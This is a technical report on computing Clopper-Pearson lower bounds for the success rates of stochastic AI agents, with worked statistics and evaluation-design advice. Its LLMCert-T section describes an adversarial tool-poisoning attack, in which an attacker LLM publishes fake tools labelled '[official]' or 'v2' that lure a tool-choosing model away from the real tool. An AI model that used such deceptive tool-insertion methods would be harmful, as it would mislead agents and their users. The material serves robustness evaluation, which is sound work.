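# Certified lower bounds on an AI agent's success rate from repeated trials and the Clopper-Pearson interval

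## What a lower bound on an agent's success rate says

An AI agent is a language model inside a program that lets it work through a task in several steps. The program gives the model a task, carries out the actions the model requests (such as a terminal command or a click on a web page) and feeds back the results until the agent stops or reaches a limit. Most agents are *stochastic agents*, meaning that their outcome can differ between runs of the same task. Running an agent repeatedly and counting the successes gives an estimate of its success rate, but with only a handful of runs, the share of successes can be well above the real rate. A certified lower bound allows for this error. It is a number, computed from the count, that the real success rate meets or exceeds with a stated confidence, such as 95%. The standard method for computing it comes from a 1934 paper by the statisticians C.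 J. Clopper and E. S. Pearson.

### Why results differ between runs

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, normally drawing each one at random from a probability distribution. A setting called temperature controls how much the draw can stray from the most likely token. Even at temperature 0, where the model always takes the most likely token, runs do not repeat exactly in practice. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, attribute this to the software that runs the model, where rounding, parallel computation, hardware-specific optimisation and the batching of requests can all shift the computed probabilities slightly. Tools, timing and the company that hosts the model can add further variation. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026), in *Identical Runs, Different Results*, fixed the agent version and the model name for hundreds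 of runs but could not control the builds, load and routing behind the hosted model.

Bjarnason and colleagues also measured how much an agent's score varies between passes over the same tasks. They used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real issues from software repositories, with automated tests to check whether the agent's fix works. They ran twelve combinations of three open-weight models, two agent programs and two temperature settings ten times each over all 500 tasks, for 60,000 runs in total. Most published scores come from a single pass, but a combination's score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which of its ten passes was used. At temperature 0 the standard deviation between passes was still 1.0 to 1.8 points, no smaller than at the ordinary settings.

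The paper describes two temperature-0 runs on an issue in the web framework Django whose first 93 tokens of reasoning were identical. At token 94, one continued with a plan to "search" for a piece of code and the other with a plan to "check" the source. The first then looked inside one assumed file and put its patch in the wrong place. The second searched the whole directory, found the right location and passed.

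An average over 500 tasks hides most of this variation, because lucky and unlucky results cancel out. For one of the combinations, Bjarnason and colleagues report an average success rate of 34.4%, a 52.9% chance that at least one of five attempts at a task succeeds, and a 15.5% chance that all five do. Five attempts would therefore give a mixture of passes and failures on roughly 37% of the tasks. In *ComponentBench* (2026), a test of agents that operate web interfaces, one agent scored 52.5% in both of two runs, even though 17.3% of the tasks changed outcome.

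Stronger models than the mid-sized ones in the SWE-bench experiment can also give inconsistent results across runs. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues, 2026) examined five runs per task of newer systems, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, on the 66 terminal tasks of Terminal-Bench 4.0. Depending on the system, between 27.3% and 42.4% of the tasks passed in some runs and failed in others. By contrast, *cua-speedrun* (Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues, 2026) ran GPT-6 Astra five times on 50 desktop tasks and got 90.8 ± 1.8%, a swing of about one task. An agent's stability on a given task therefore has to be measured, even if the model is strong.

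### From runs to a count

Much of the variation between runs is harmless. Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, gave six models simulated tools that always returned the same output for the same input, and ran 19 tasks ten times on each model. The models still varied in which tools they called, and varied more in the arguments they passed. Only the choice of tools was significantly related to whether the model got the task right.

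A *trial* is one complete run of the agent from a fresh start, scored only on its outcome, with 1 for success and 0 for failure. The score is a *Bernoulli* variable, a random quantity that is either 0 or 1, and its one parameter is the probability p of a 1. Here p is the agent's *success rate*, the probability that a trial succeeds when a stated random process, the *test distribution*, draws the task, the starting conditions and any disturbance. Changing the test distribution can change p even if the agent stays the same.

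A run with many steps counts as one trial. Yeon, Chaudhary and Singh (2025), in *Quantitative Certification of Agentic Tool Selection*, tested agents that had to pick a suitable tool in each of ten rounds, where each choice influenced the tools offered in the next round. They scored the whole sequence 1 if every choice was acceptable and 0 otherwise. Counting each round as a trial would have treated dependent rounds as independent.

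Now suppose n trials are *independent and identically distributed* (i.i.d.), meaning that no trial affects another and the same process draws them all. The number of successes K then follows the *binomial* distribution:

P(K = k) = (n choose k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

The factor pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ is the probability of one particular sequence with k successes, and "n choose k" is the number of such sequences. The observed share k/n, called the *pass rate*, estimates p but can be far from it when n is small.

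An agent that succeeds in ten trials out of ten has a pass rate of 1.00, but an agent with a success rate of 0.90 would produce the same record with probability 0.90¹⁰, about 0.35, so the record hardly rules out 0.90. At a success rate of 0.80 the probability is 0.11, and at 0.70 it is 0.028. The Clopper-Pearson lower bound at 95% confidence is the success rate at which a result at least this good would have probability exactly 5%. For ten out of ten the bound is 0.741, and for five out of five it is 0.549. An agent that fails 45% of the time on a task would therefore pass every trial in about one in twenty sets of five trials, and an evaluation of the kind Sediqin and colleagues ran would then label the task "stable".

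### What the 95% refers to

The *confidence level*, written 1 − α, describes the procedure that turns counts into bounds. If the whole experiment were repeated many times, with ten new trials each time, the success rate p would stay fixed while the count and the bound varied. A 95% procedure gives a bound at or below p in at least 95% of the repetitions, whatever the value of p. *Coverage* is the actual percentage at a given value of p.

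With ten trials, ten successes give a lower bound of 0.741, nine give 0.606 and eight give 0.493. The coverage at a true success rate p is one minus the total probability of the success counts whose bound exceeds p.

| True success rate | Counts that give a false bound | Probability of a false bound | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 9 or 10 | 4.6% | 95.4% |
| 0.65 | 10 | 1.3% | 98.7% |
| 0.70 | 10 | 2.8% | 97.2% |
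| 0.74 | 10 | 4.9% | 95.1% |
| 0.80 | none | 0% | 100% |

Coverage is at least 95%, and often higher because the number of successes must be a whole number. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026), which applies the bound to systems built from several agents, gives a short proof that the guarantee holds for every number of trials and every success rate. The proof requires i.i.d. trials with an observed outcome for each, and it uses no large-sample approximation.

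A 95% lower bound of 0.741 does not mean that there is a 95% probability that p is above 0.741, and the actual probability can be far from 95%. Suppose a company tests 1,000 agents with ten trials each. Unknown to the testers, 900 of the agents have a success rate of 0.70 and 100 have a success rate of 0.90. About 25 of the weaker agents and 35 of the stronger ones will score ten out of ten. All 60 receive the bound 0.741, which is false for the 25 weaker ones, so about 42% of the bounds for agents with perfect records are wrong. The procedure still meets its 95% guarantee, because only about 25 of all 1,000 bounds are false.

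Calculating a probability for p also requires a prior, which states how plausible each value of p was before the test. If all values between 0 and 1 were equally plausible, ten successes in ten trials would leave a 96% probability that p exceeds 0.741. For the company described above, the probability is 58%. The Clopper-Pearson bound doesn't use a prior, so it doesn't give the probability that p exceeds the bound for the particular agent tested.

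### One-sided and two-sided intervals

A one-sided 95% lower bound allows up to a 5% chance that the bound is above the true success rate. The usual two-sided 95% interval allows up to a 2.5% chance of error at each end, so its lower end is more cautious. For ten successes in ten trials, the one-sided bound is 0.741, while the two-sided interval runs from 0.692 to 1. Much statistical software returns two-sided intervals by default, but the one-sided 95% bound can be read from the lower end of a two-sided 90% interval.

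If the question is whether an agent is good enough, the one-sided lower bound is the natural choice, because the claim still holds if the true success rate is higher than estimated. The testers have to choose the bound before they see the results. If they look at the count first and then report whichever 95% bound seems more interesting, lower or upper, they can be wrong up to 10% of the time.

The choice between a one-sided and a two-sided bound can decide whether an agent passes a test. *AgentAssay* (2026), a framework for checking that an agent still works after a change, passes an agent only if the lower end of the interval for its success rate reaches a required threshold. Its formal guarantee uses the two-sided interval, with α/2 at the lower end. At α = 0.05 and a threshold of 0.70, an agent that succeeded in ten out of ten trials would fail with the two-sided bound (0.692) but pass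 with the one-sided bound (0.741). The framework's proof limits the chance of passing an inadequate agent to α, but the two-sided interval limits it to α/2, so the test is stricter than stated and needs more trials than a one-sided test at α.

### What "certified" means

In some branches of machine learning, certifying a system means proving that it behaves correctly for every input within some distance of a given one. Yeon and colleagues point out that this approach is hard to apply to an agent that chooses tools by reading their descriptions, because text has no natural measure of such distance and many of the models cannot be inspected. Their certificate is instead a high-confidence bound on a probability, for an explicitly specified distribution of tools.

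"Certified" has the same statistical sense in the rest of this report. A *certificate* consists of a lower bound, its confidence level, the test distribution, the test that decides what counts as success, and the *threat model*, which describes who or what may disturb the agent and how. The guarantee is finite-sample, so it holds for ten trials as well as ten thousand, provided the assumptions hold. It does not rule out failure. Even 1,000 successes in 1,000 trials give a 95% lower bound of 0.997, which allows for an average of three failures per thousand runs, and no number of successes will bring the bound to 1.

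### Lower bounds, and when to use an upper one

Testers can use a lower bound to show that an agent is reliable enough. They fix a required success rate in advance and accept the agent if the bound reaches it. An agent with ten successes in ten trials meets a requirement of 0.70 but not one of 0.90, because ten trials don't provide enough evidence for the higher rate. The agent's success rate may still be 0.90 or higher, and more trials may settle the question.

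A lower bound can also show that an agent has a capability at all, which matters most when the capability is dangerous. A single genuine success already establishes that p is above zero, and the bound indicates how far above. One success in ten trials gives a 95% bound of only 0.005, while three in ten give 0.087. Even a low bound may be enough to cause concern, because an attacker can try again. If attempts are independent, a success rate of 0.087 gives a 0.84 probability of at least one success in twenty attempts.

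With no successes, the lower bound is zero, whatever the number of trials. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) reports this problem when sampling a model for harmful outputs and finding none, and notes that rare behaviour can take an enormous number of samples before the lower bound rises above zero. A tester who wants to claim that something seldom happens needs an upper bound. Zero successes in ten trials give a 95% upper bound of 0.259, which is 1 minus 0.741, the lower bound for ten successes in ten trials. An upper bound can also show that an agent is weak, which is why Yeon and colleagues report one. Under two of their stress tests, the upper bound on the rate of acceptable choices fell to about 0.20, so good scores on an undisturbed set of tools did not guarantee good choices under stress. An ordinary reliability claim needs only one of the two bounds,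 since the upper bound on the failure rate is 1 minus the lower bound on the success rate.

Claims that an agent lacks a capability need particular care about how the trials were run. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) consider a dangerous task with four milestones. Testers start the agent ten times from a prepared state before each milestone, and it fails every time. The researchers ask how many attempts the agent could make in deployment before its chance of completing the whole task might exceed 1%, counting each try at a milestone as one attempt. At 97.5% confidence, the forty failures support a limit of 169 attempts if every failure sends the agent back to the start, but only 10 if it keeps the milestones it has passed. Both limits also assume that the agent is never more likely to pass a milestone in deployment than from the prepared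 state, which the forty trials do not test.

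## Defining the trial, the success test and the threat model

Testers should settle the tasks, the working conditions and the rule for success before the first run, because choices made after seeing results can bias the success count. In *How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?*, Vincent, Nishimura and colleagues (2024) recommend a written testing plan for robots that learn from human demonstrations, stating the number of runs and the rule for drawing starting conditions. A plan for a software agent needs a few more entries.

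### What the plan contains

The plan has to specify everything that can change the agent's behaviour: the exact version of the model, the prompt, the surrounding program, the tools, and settings such as temperature. If any of these changes, the earlier trials were of a different agent. Testers can record a revision number for an open-weight model, but for a company-hosted model they may only be able to record its name and the dates of the runs.

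The plan also specifies the source of the tasks. Testers can run a single task many times, so that p is the success rate on that task, or draw a new task for each trial, so that p is the average success rate over the source. An average of 0.75 could come from an agent that succeeds three times in four on every task, or from one that always succeeds on three quarters of the tasks and never on the rest. The plan describes the starting state as well. Testers need to restore files, accounts and memory before each trial, since anything left over from one run can affect the next.

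The plan should also set limits on steps, time and spending. Some runs that would succeed after 80 steps fail if the limit is 50, so p depends on the limit. Finally, the plan should state the number of trials and α. Vincent and colleagues warn against running trials until enough have succeeded, and against conditions that drift during the test, such as the light in a laboratory at sunset.

A lower bound holds only for the setting in which the trials took place, and small changes in conditions can greatly change the success rate. Vincent and colleagues took a robot that had learned to pour ice from a red cup into a sink and ran it 50 times in each of two new settings. It succeeded 38 times when nothing else in view was red, but only 4 times when another red object was present. The 95% lower bounds were 0.641 and 0.035, calculated with a method that is related to Clopper-Pearson but gives slightly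 tighter bounds. In simulation, a robot that handled a can did much worse after the researchers changed the colours of the can and the floor, while one that lifted a cube still did well after they changed the cube's colour.

### Runs without a clear result

Some runs end without a usable result, because the program crashes or the scorer cannot read the output. When the aim is a lower bound, these runs should count as failures.

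Suppose 100 trials produce 90 successes, 4 failures and 6 crashes. If the crashes count as failures, the 95% Clopper-Pearson lower bound is 0.836. If the testers leave them out, they have 90 successes in 94 trials and a bound of 0.905. An agent required to have a success rate of at least 0.90 would pass only if the testers left out the crashes.

Scoring a crash as 0 keeps the lower bound valid whatever the crashed runs would have produced, because it can only reduce the count of successes, and a smaller count never raises the bound. Leaving crashed runs out, or replacing them with new ones, means the bound applies to the success rate among runs that finish. If the agent crashes mainly on runs that are already going badly, such as those where it is stuck in a loop, this rate will be higher than the one its users experience.

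Faults that cannot depend on the agent, such as a machine startup failure before the agent receives its task, are a reasonable exception. Testers can replace the affected runs without biasing the result, provided the plan states the rule in advance.

When a tester wants an upper bound, to show that an agent seldom succeeds, the safe choice is instead to count an unreadable run as a success.

### Turning many steps into one outcome

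A strict success test scores a run 1 only if every step is correct. If Z₁ to Z_R are the scores of R steps, the outcome of the trial is their product:

Z = Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Z_R

A more lenient test scores the run by where it ends up, so the agent can make a mistake and correct it.

The two tests can give very different success rates for the same agent. Suppose a task has ten steps and each attempt at a step succeeds with probability 0.95, independently of the others. Without retries, the agent completes the task with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60. If it may retry each failed step once, it fails a step with probability 0.05² and completes the task with probability about 0.975. If a certificate omits the rule on retries, its bound could apply to either rate.

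Whether the success test should allow retries depends on whether a mistake can be undone. Yeon and colleagues used the strict test in their experiment on tool choice, but also tried a version with retries. In one of their stress tests, with a single round of misleading tools, the upper bound on the success rate was 0.50 without retries and 0.57 with one retry. It rose to 0.70 when the agent had two retries and could see what the earlier calls had returned. They kept the strict test for irreversible actions, such as leaking a password, because a later correct choice cannot undo them.

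Sometimes success also requires the agent to avoid certain actions during the task. Yeon and colleagues scored a choice of tool as wrong if the tool did the job but required administrator rights that the user did not have. The human or automated grader can also make mistakes, which the later section on wrong scores covers.

### From a threat model to a test distribution

Before testers can run trials, they have to turn the threat model from a description in words into a random process that draws a disturbance. If u is the task and d the disturbance, each trial draws u from a task source U and d from a distribution Δ, which may depend on the task. The success rate is then

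p = P(success), where u ~ U and d ~ Δ(· | u)

and it averages over the tasks, the disturbances and the agent's own randomness. The process must draw a new disturbance for every trial. If testers drew one misleading web page and used it in all 1,000 trials, the result would apply to that page alone.

The simplest disturbances are natural ones, such as sensor errors or slow connections, which do not respond to what the agent does. Testers need to specify how large these disturbances are and how often they occur.

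Each trial can draw its attack at random from a fixed list. The success rate p is then an average over the list. If one attack out of twenty always defeats the agent and the others never do, p is 0.95, but someone who knows which attack works can defeat the agent every time. A guarantee for each attack requires a separate set of trials for each.

A more demanding test uses an attack generator, a program that adjusts its next move in response to the agent's actions within a trial. The whole exchange counts as one trial, and the trials stay independent as long as the generator resets before each one. If it kept what it learned from earlier trials, later trials would be harder and the binomial formula would no longer apply.

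### LLMCert-T: ten rounds of misleading tools

LLMCert-T, the framework Yeon and colleagues built for their experiment, uses a generator of this kind. It tests agents that choose from a pool of tools too large for a language model to read in full. A search program, the *retriever*, compares each tool's description with the user's request and passes the ten best matches to the model, which picks one. The model sees each tool's name, description, parameters and permission level, but not its code.

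In the threat model, an attacker can publish new tools but cannot alter the existing tools, the retriever or the model. The attacker knows the user's request and sees which tool the model chose in the previous round. Yeon and colleagues simulated this attacker with another language model, which wrote five new tools each round to replace the previous five. In some tests, fixed rules then copied the parameters of the last tool chosen or added labels such as "v2" and "[official]". For a request to book a meeting room, one of the generated tools was named "TimeBridge Pro [official]" and described as offering verified room booking. The tool did nothing, but the model chose it over the real one.

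The main experiment fills in the plan as follows.

| Entry | Setting |
|---|---|
| Agent | One of four open-weight models at a recorded revision and temperature 0.7, with a fixed retriever |
| Tasks | Requests from a function-calling benchmark, with varied wording and surrounding text |
| Starting state | Original tool pool, no earlier choice, generator reset |
| Limits | Ten rounds, five inserted tools at a time |
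| Success test | An acceptable choice in all ten rounds, according to a judge model |
| Trials and α | 1,000 trials, α = 0.05 |

On the original pool, the four models had lower bounds of 0.69 to 0.75 for a single choice. Two stress tests reduced success the most: one added attractive tools that did not do the job, and the other added near-copies that crowded the real tool out of the ten. Llama-3.1 succeeded in about 180 of the 1,000 trials in each test, which gives an upper bound of 0.20. Its upper bounds were higher in other tests, at 0.65 for tools with excessive permissions, 0.73 for descriptions that provoked a refusal and 0.75 for tools that served a related but different request. The 0.75 is not evidence of a drop, because it is no lower than Llama-3.1's lower bound on the original pool.

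Yeon and colleagues need an upper bound to show this weakness. With 180 successes in 1,000 trials, the lower bound is 0.16, which does not rule out a success rate of 0.90. The upper bound does rule it out, and is far below the lower bounds for the original pool. An earlier version of the paper, which used the name ToolCert, reported lower bounds close to zero under attack. Such a bound holds for any agent, however reliable, so it can't show a weakness.

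If the test uses only one of the attackers that the threat model allows, an upper bound on the agent's success rate also holds for the worst case, because the most effective attacker would leave that rate no higher than the tested attacker does. A lower bound from the same test does not carry over to stronger attackers.

When the judge model's output was still unreadable after three retries, the researchers scored the trial 0. This makes the upper bound slightly too low, whereas a cautious scoring rule would make it too high. Fewer than 0.4% of trials were scored this way, so correcting them would raise the bound by less than half a percentage point.

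A larger concern is that the figures for the original pool refer to a single choice, while a trial under attack requires ten acceptable choices in a row. This difference can't account for most of the drop. After one round, when both figures refer to a single choice, the upper bound for attractive but useless tools was already 0.50. Choices within a trial are also far from independent. If they were independent and each had a success rate of 0.77, as Llama-3.1 did on the original pool, all ten would be acceptable in only 7% of trials, even without an attack. In the test with related but different tools, about 72% of trials had ten acceptable choices in a row.

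Yeon and colleagues also measured how much the generator gained from seeing the model's choices, by comparing it with two generators that had the same number of attempts but did not see them. For attractive but useless tools, the upper bounds were 0.37 and 0.43 without this feedback and 0.20 with it. For near-copies, they were 0.24 and 0.27 without feedback. The upper bound with no inserted tools was 0.81, so most of the fall occurred without feedback. This suggests that feedback played a smaller role than Yeon and colleagues claim in concluding that it drives most of the gap.

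The result depends on the threat model. The upper bound for attractive but useless tools was 0.39 with one inserted tool instead of five, and 0.09 with ten. The bound was 0.43 when a suitable tool always reached the model, which a company that runs its own tool registry might guarantee.

### CORE-RL: noisy sensors and motors

*CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) applies similar methods to natural noise. Its agents are small neural networks that control simulated robots, and its framework is meant for a buyer who can run a controller but not inspect it. For each of three tasks, the researchers trained one controller with each of four methods: PPO and TRPO, which optimise only for reward, and PPO-Lagrangian and TRPO-Lagrangian, which also penalise unsafe behaviour. The results therefore describe those particular controllers, not the methods in general.

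A trial fails if the robot misses its goal or its total safety cost exceeds a limit of 100. The results for a four-legged robot show why the test needs both conditions. Without noise, the TRPO controller missed its goal in only 1.5% of trials but exceeded the safety limit in 99.8%. With moderate sensor noise, the PPO controller never exceeded the limit in 10,000 trials but missed its goal in 86% of them.

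The researchers required 95% reliability, meaning a lower bound on the success rate of at least 0.95. Without noise, only two of the twelve controllers passed. Both were trained with TRPO-Lagrangian, with lower bounds of 0.990 for the four-legged robot and 0.967 for a simple robot that had to reach a goal. The TRPO-Lagrangian controller for a simulated car narrowly missed, at 0.949.

GS and colleagues then added random errors to the sensor readings, the motor commands or both. They computed a separate bound from 10,000 trials at each combination of noise levels, and corrected the bounds so that the 90% confidence level applied to all of them jointly. The table gives the lower bounds on the success rate for the simple robot with its TRPO-Lagrangian controller. Noise levels are relative to the range of each reading or command.

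| Sensor noise | No motor noise | Motor noise 0.05 | Motor noise 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| 0.10 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.31 |

Motor noise made almost no difference, but the controller failed the requirement at both levels of sensor noise. A single bound for an even mixture of the nine conditions would have hidden this pattern. The four-legged robot was sensitive to both kinds of noise. Its lower bound fell from 0.990 to 0.861 with the smaller amount of motor noise alone, and to 0.074 with the smaller amount of sensor noise alone.

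GS and colleagues use the conditions in which a controller passes to map where it is safe to operate. The boundaries of such a map depend partly on chance. The car controller that failed without noise, at 0.949, passed with the two levels of motor noise, at 0.951 and 0.952. The noise probably did not help, since differences this small can easily arise by chance between sets of 10,000 trials.

A disturbance's label is also an unreliable guide to its severity. When the researchers rearranged the car's surroundings, the PPO controller broke the safety limit in 91% of trials with the "mild" changes and in 68% with the "hard" ones. Similarly, "adversarial" changes of up to 0.06 to the simple robot's sensor readings left its lower bound at 0.97, although random noise of 0.05 had reduced it to 0.60. The 0.06 and 0.05 may not be comparable, because the random noise scales with the range of each reading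 while the limit on the attack applies to each component directly. A threat model should therefore state a disturbance's units and how it is generated.

The safety limit had a large effect on the results. For the four-legged robot with the TRPO-Lagrangian controller, the average lower bound over the nine adversarial conditions was 0.97 with a limit of 100, 0.62 with a limit of 50 and 0.20 with a limit of 25, which was the cost limit used in training.

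## Computing the Clopper-Pearson lower bound

A pass rate is of little use without some measure of how far it may be from the agent's true success rate. Clopper and Pearson (1934) start from this problem in *The use of confidence or fiducial limits*, noting that statisticians traditionally attached a standard error, which estimates how much a figure would typically vary from sample to sample. For a pass rate p̂ = k/n, the usual standard error is √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n). This formula fails when the agent passes every trial, because ten successes in ten trials, for example, give a standard error of zero, which would mean that ten trials are enough to be certain the agent never fails.

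Limits calculated from the binomial distribution itself avoid this problem. *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2013) describes the Clopper-Pearson interval as by far the most widely used "exact" interval. Here, "exact" means that coverage never falls below the stated level.

### Ruling out success rates that are too low

The lower bound comes from testing every possible success rate p against the observed result. If an agent succeeds in 95 out of 100 trials, the binomial formula gives the probability of at least 95 successes for each value of p.

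| Candidate success rate | Probability of 95 or more successes in 100 |
|---|---|
| 0.85 | 0.2% |
| 0.88 | 1.5% |
| 0.89 | 3.0% |
| 0.90 | 5.8% |
| 0.92 | 18.0% |
| 0.95 | 61.6% |

The probabilities are easiest to calculate from the failures, since 95 or more successes means at most five failures. At a success rate of 0.90, the probabilities of 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 failures are 0.00003, 0.0003, 0.0016, 0.0059, 0.0159 and 0.0339, which add up to 0.0576.

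With α = 0.05, the testers discard every candidate success rate at which the probability of scoring 95 or more is below 5%. They discard 0.85, 0.88 and 0.89, and keep 0.90 and everything above it. The boundary, at about 0.898, is the 95% lower bound. The bound falls to 0.874 at 99% confidence, because the testers discard fewer candidates, and rises to 0.909 at 90% confidence.

The test uses the probability of 95 or more successes because any single count is improbable when there are many trials. An agent with a success rate of 0.95 scores exactly 95 out of 100 with probability 18%, but exactly 9,500 out of 10,000 with probability under 2%. If the testers applied the 5% rule to exact counts, a score of 9,500 would rule out every candidate rate, including the true one.

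Statisticians call this procedure inverting a test. *Confidence Bounds & Intervals for Parameters Relating to the Binomial* (Scholz, 2007) presents it as a general link between tests and confidence limits. For each candidate rate p₀, the testers check whether the data are strong enough evidence that the true rate is higher. The candidates they cannot reject at level α form a set that contains the true rate with probability at least 1 − α. For success counts, this set always contains every value above a single boundary and none below it.

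### The equation and its solution

For k successes in n trials, the bound is the value of p that solves

P(K ≥ k) = Σ (n choose i) · pⁱ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = α

where the sum runs from i = k to i = n. If k is at least 1, the equation has exactly one solution, because the left-hand side rises continuously from 0 at p = 0 to 1 at p = 1.

The probability of k or more successes always rises with p. To see why, we can model each trial as drawing a random number uniformly between 0 and 1 and succeeding if the number is below p. If p increases while the numbers stay the same, some failures may become successes, but no success can become a failure.

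The same picture leads to a formula for the bound. At least k of the n trials succeed exactly when the k-th smallest of the n random numbers is below p. The k-th smallest number follows a *Beta distribution*, a standard distribution for quantities between 0 and 1, with parameters k and n − k + 1. P(K ≥ k) is therefore the probability that a Beta(k, n − k + 1) variable is below p. The bound is the value at which this probability equals α, known as the α-quantile:

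L(k) = α-quantile of Beta(k, n − k + 1)

Scholz reaches the same result by differentiating the sum with respect to p. All but one of the terms cancel, leaving k · (n choose k) · pᵏ⁻¹ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ. This derivative is positive for every p between 0 and 1 and is also the density of the Beta(k, n − k + 1) distribution.

Most statistical software includes a Beta quantile function, so the calculation takes only a few lines:

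```
lower_bound(k, n, alpha):
    if k == 0:
        return 0
    return beta_quantile(alpha, k, n - k + 1)
```

The beta quantile function is `qbeta` in R, `BETAINV` in Excel and `scipy.stats.beta.ppf` in Python. For 95 successes in 100 trials at α = 0.05, the lower bound is the 5% quantile of Beta(95, 6), which is 0.8977. Scholz gives a test case for implementations, in which four successes in 500 trials should produce a 95% lower bound of 0.002737.

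Without a Beta function, a program can find the boundary by repeatedly halving the range that contains it:

```
low, high = 0, 1
repeat 50 times:
    mid = (low + high) / 2
    if P(K >= k) at success rate mid < alpha:
        low = mid
    else:
        high = mid
return low
```

The program returns the lower end of the final range, so that any remaining numerical error makes the bound slightly too low instead of too high. Testers should also round down. For a computed bound of 0.8977, a formal certificate should state 0.897, because 0.898 is slightly more than the data support.

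A common programming error is to mix up the parameters for the two bounds. The upper bound is the (1 − α)-quantile of Beta(k + 1, n − k). Using those parameters for the lower bound credits the agent with one extra success, so 95 successes in 100 trials give 0.911 instead of 0.898. *Estimating Instrument Performance* (Lu, 2020), a technical note from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, contains the reverse error. It gives 0.929 as the 95% upper bound for 17 successes in 20 trials, which is the 95% quantile of Beta(17, 4), the distribution for the lower bound. The correct upper bound is 0.958. The note's lower bounds are correct.

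The formula uses the Beta distribution only as a calculation tool, not to describe how probable each success rate is. As Lu explains, a tester who starts out considering all success rates equally plausible should end up with a different distribution, Beta(k + 1, n − k + 1).

### No successes, one success or nothing but successes

If an agent never succeeds, the same test gives a lower bound of 0. Every success rate gives zero or more successes with probability 1, so the testers cannot discard any candidate rate. The code has to handle this case separately because a Beta distribution cannot have 0 as a parameter.

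If every trial succeeds, P(K ≥ n) is simply pⁿ. Setting this equal to α gives

L(n) = α^(1/n)

At 95% confidence, the lower bound for a perfect record is 0.741 for ten trials and 0.970 for 100. Scholz describes a shortcut, the Rule of Three, which puts the bound for n trials at about 1 − 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. The shortcut works well for 100 trials or more, but for ten it gives 0.70, which is noticeably too low.

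One success also has a simple formula. The probability of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, so the bound is

L(1) = 1 − (1 − α)^(1/n)

With one success in n trials, the lower bound at 95% confidence is roughly 0.05/n, or about a twentieth of the pass rate for any n. One success in 100 trials gives a pass rate of 0.01 and a lower bound of about 0.0005.

### Why the guarantee holds

Let p be the true success rate. The bound L(k) is false if it is above p. P(K ≥ k) increases with the success rate and equals α when that rate is L(k), so L(k) is above p exactly when P(K ≥ k) at p is less than α.

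Let c be the smallest count for which P(K ≥ c) is less than α. Because P(K ≥ k) decreases as k increases, the bound is false exactly when the agent scores c or more. By the definition of c, this happens with probability less than α. If no such c exists, the bound is never false.

Coverage is therefore at least 1 − α for every p and every n, provided the count follows the binomial distribution. This requires the trials to be i.i.d. and their number not to depend on the results. *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* points out that the binomial is unusual among distributions because researchers can often be sure it describes their data accurately, not just approximately. For an agent, whether it does depends on how carefully the testers reset and randomise the trials.

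### Why coverage is usually above 95%

An agent can score 95 or 96 out of 100, but nothing in between. The bound can therefore take only 101 different values in a test of 100 trials. At 95% confidence, the six highest scores give these bounds:

| Successes in 100 | 95 | 96 | 97 | 98 | 99 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower bound | 0.898 | 0.911 | 0.924 | 0.938 | 0.953 | 0.970 |

These bounds give the following coverage:

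| True success rate | Scores that give a false bound | Probability of a false bound | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.897 | 95 to 100 | 4.8% | 95.2% |
| 0.900 | 96 to 100 | 2.4% | 97.6% |
| 0.950 | 99 or 100 | 3.7% | 96.3% |
| 0.980 | none | 0% | 100% |

As the true success rate rises from 0.897 to 0.900, it passes the lower bound for a score of 95. That score then no longer gives a false bound, so coverage jumps. At a true success rate of 0.900, only scores of 96 or more give a false bound, and the agent scores that high with probability 2.4%. If a score of 95 also gave a false bound, the probability of error would be 5.8%, which is above the 5% limit.

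Scholz shows that coverage comes arbitrarily close to 95% as the true success rate approaches each possible lower bound from below. Testers therefore cannot claim a confidence level above 95%. The actual coverage may be higher, but how much higher depends on the true success rate, which they don't know.

Raising the bound would break the guarantee. Suppose another rule gave a bound of 0.905 for 95 successes in 100 trials, and at least that much for any higher count. If the true success rate were 0.900, the bound would exceed it whenever the count was 95 or more, which has a probability of 5.8%. The same argument works for any count and any number of trials. If a rule's bound depends only on the count and never decreases as the count rises, it cannot exceed the Clopper-Pearson lower bound without its coverage falling below 1 − α for some success rate.

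Some statisticians think this guarantee makes the bounds too conservative, and prefer approximate methods whose coverage is sometimes above the stated level and sometimes below it. Scholz prefers the Clopper-Pearson bounds for rare accidents and defects, and regards any extra coverage as a bonus. Some regulators require exact intervals, according to *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion*.

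### Using α/2 for a one-sided claim

The *AgentAssay* rule uses the lower end of a two-sided 95% interval for a one-sided claim. This allows an error of only α/2, so the result is a 97.5% lower bound. For 95 successes in 100 trials, it is 0.887, while the 95% lower bound is 0.898, so an agent that should pass a requirement of 0.89 would fail. For Lu's example of 17 successes in 20 trials, the two bounds are 0.621 and 0.656.

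The mistake also increases the number of trials needed. Scholz finds that, for a record with no failures, the two-sided bound needs about 23% more trials, all of them successful, to reach the same value as the one-sided bound. An agent with 100 successes in 100 trials would need 124 in 124. The increase is larger when some trials fail. At the same pass rate of 95%, the two-sided bound needs about a third more trials to match the one-sided bound of 0.898.

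The mistake understates how often the agent is known to succeed, which is conservative for a reliability claim but not for a claim about a dangerous capability.

Dividing α by two is correct when a claim depends on two bounds at once. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) gives an example for agents that modify themselves. To check whether a change has helped, testers run the old and new versions on the same tasks and look at the tasks where only one version succeeds. Let d be the probability that only one version succeeds on a task, and q the probability that it is the new version when this happens. The change then improves the success rate by (2q − 1)d.

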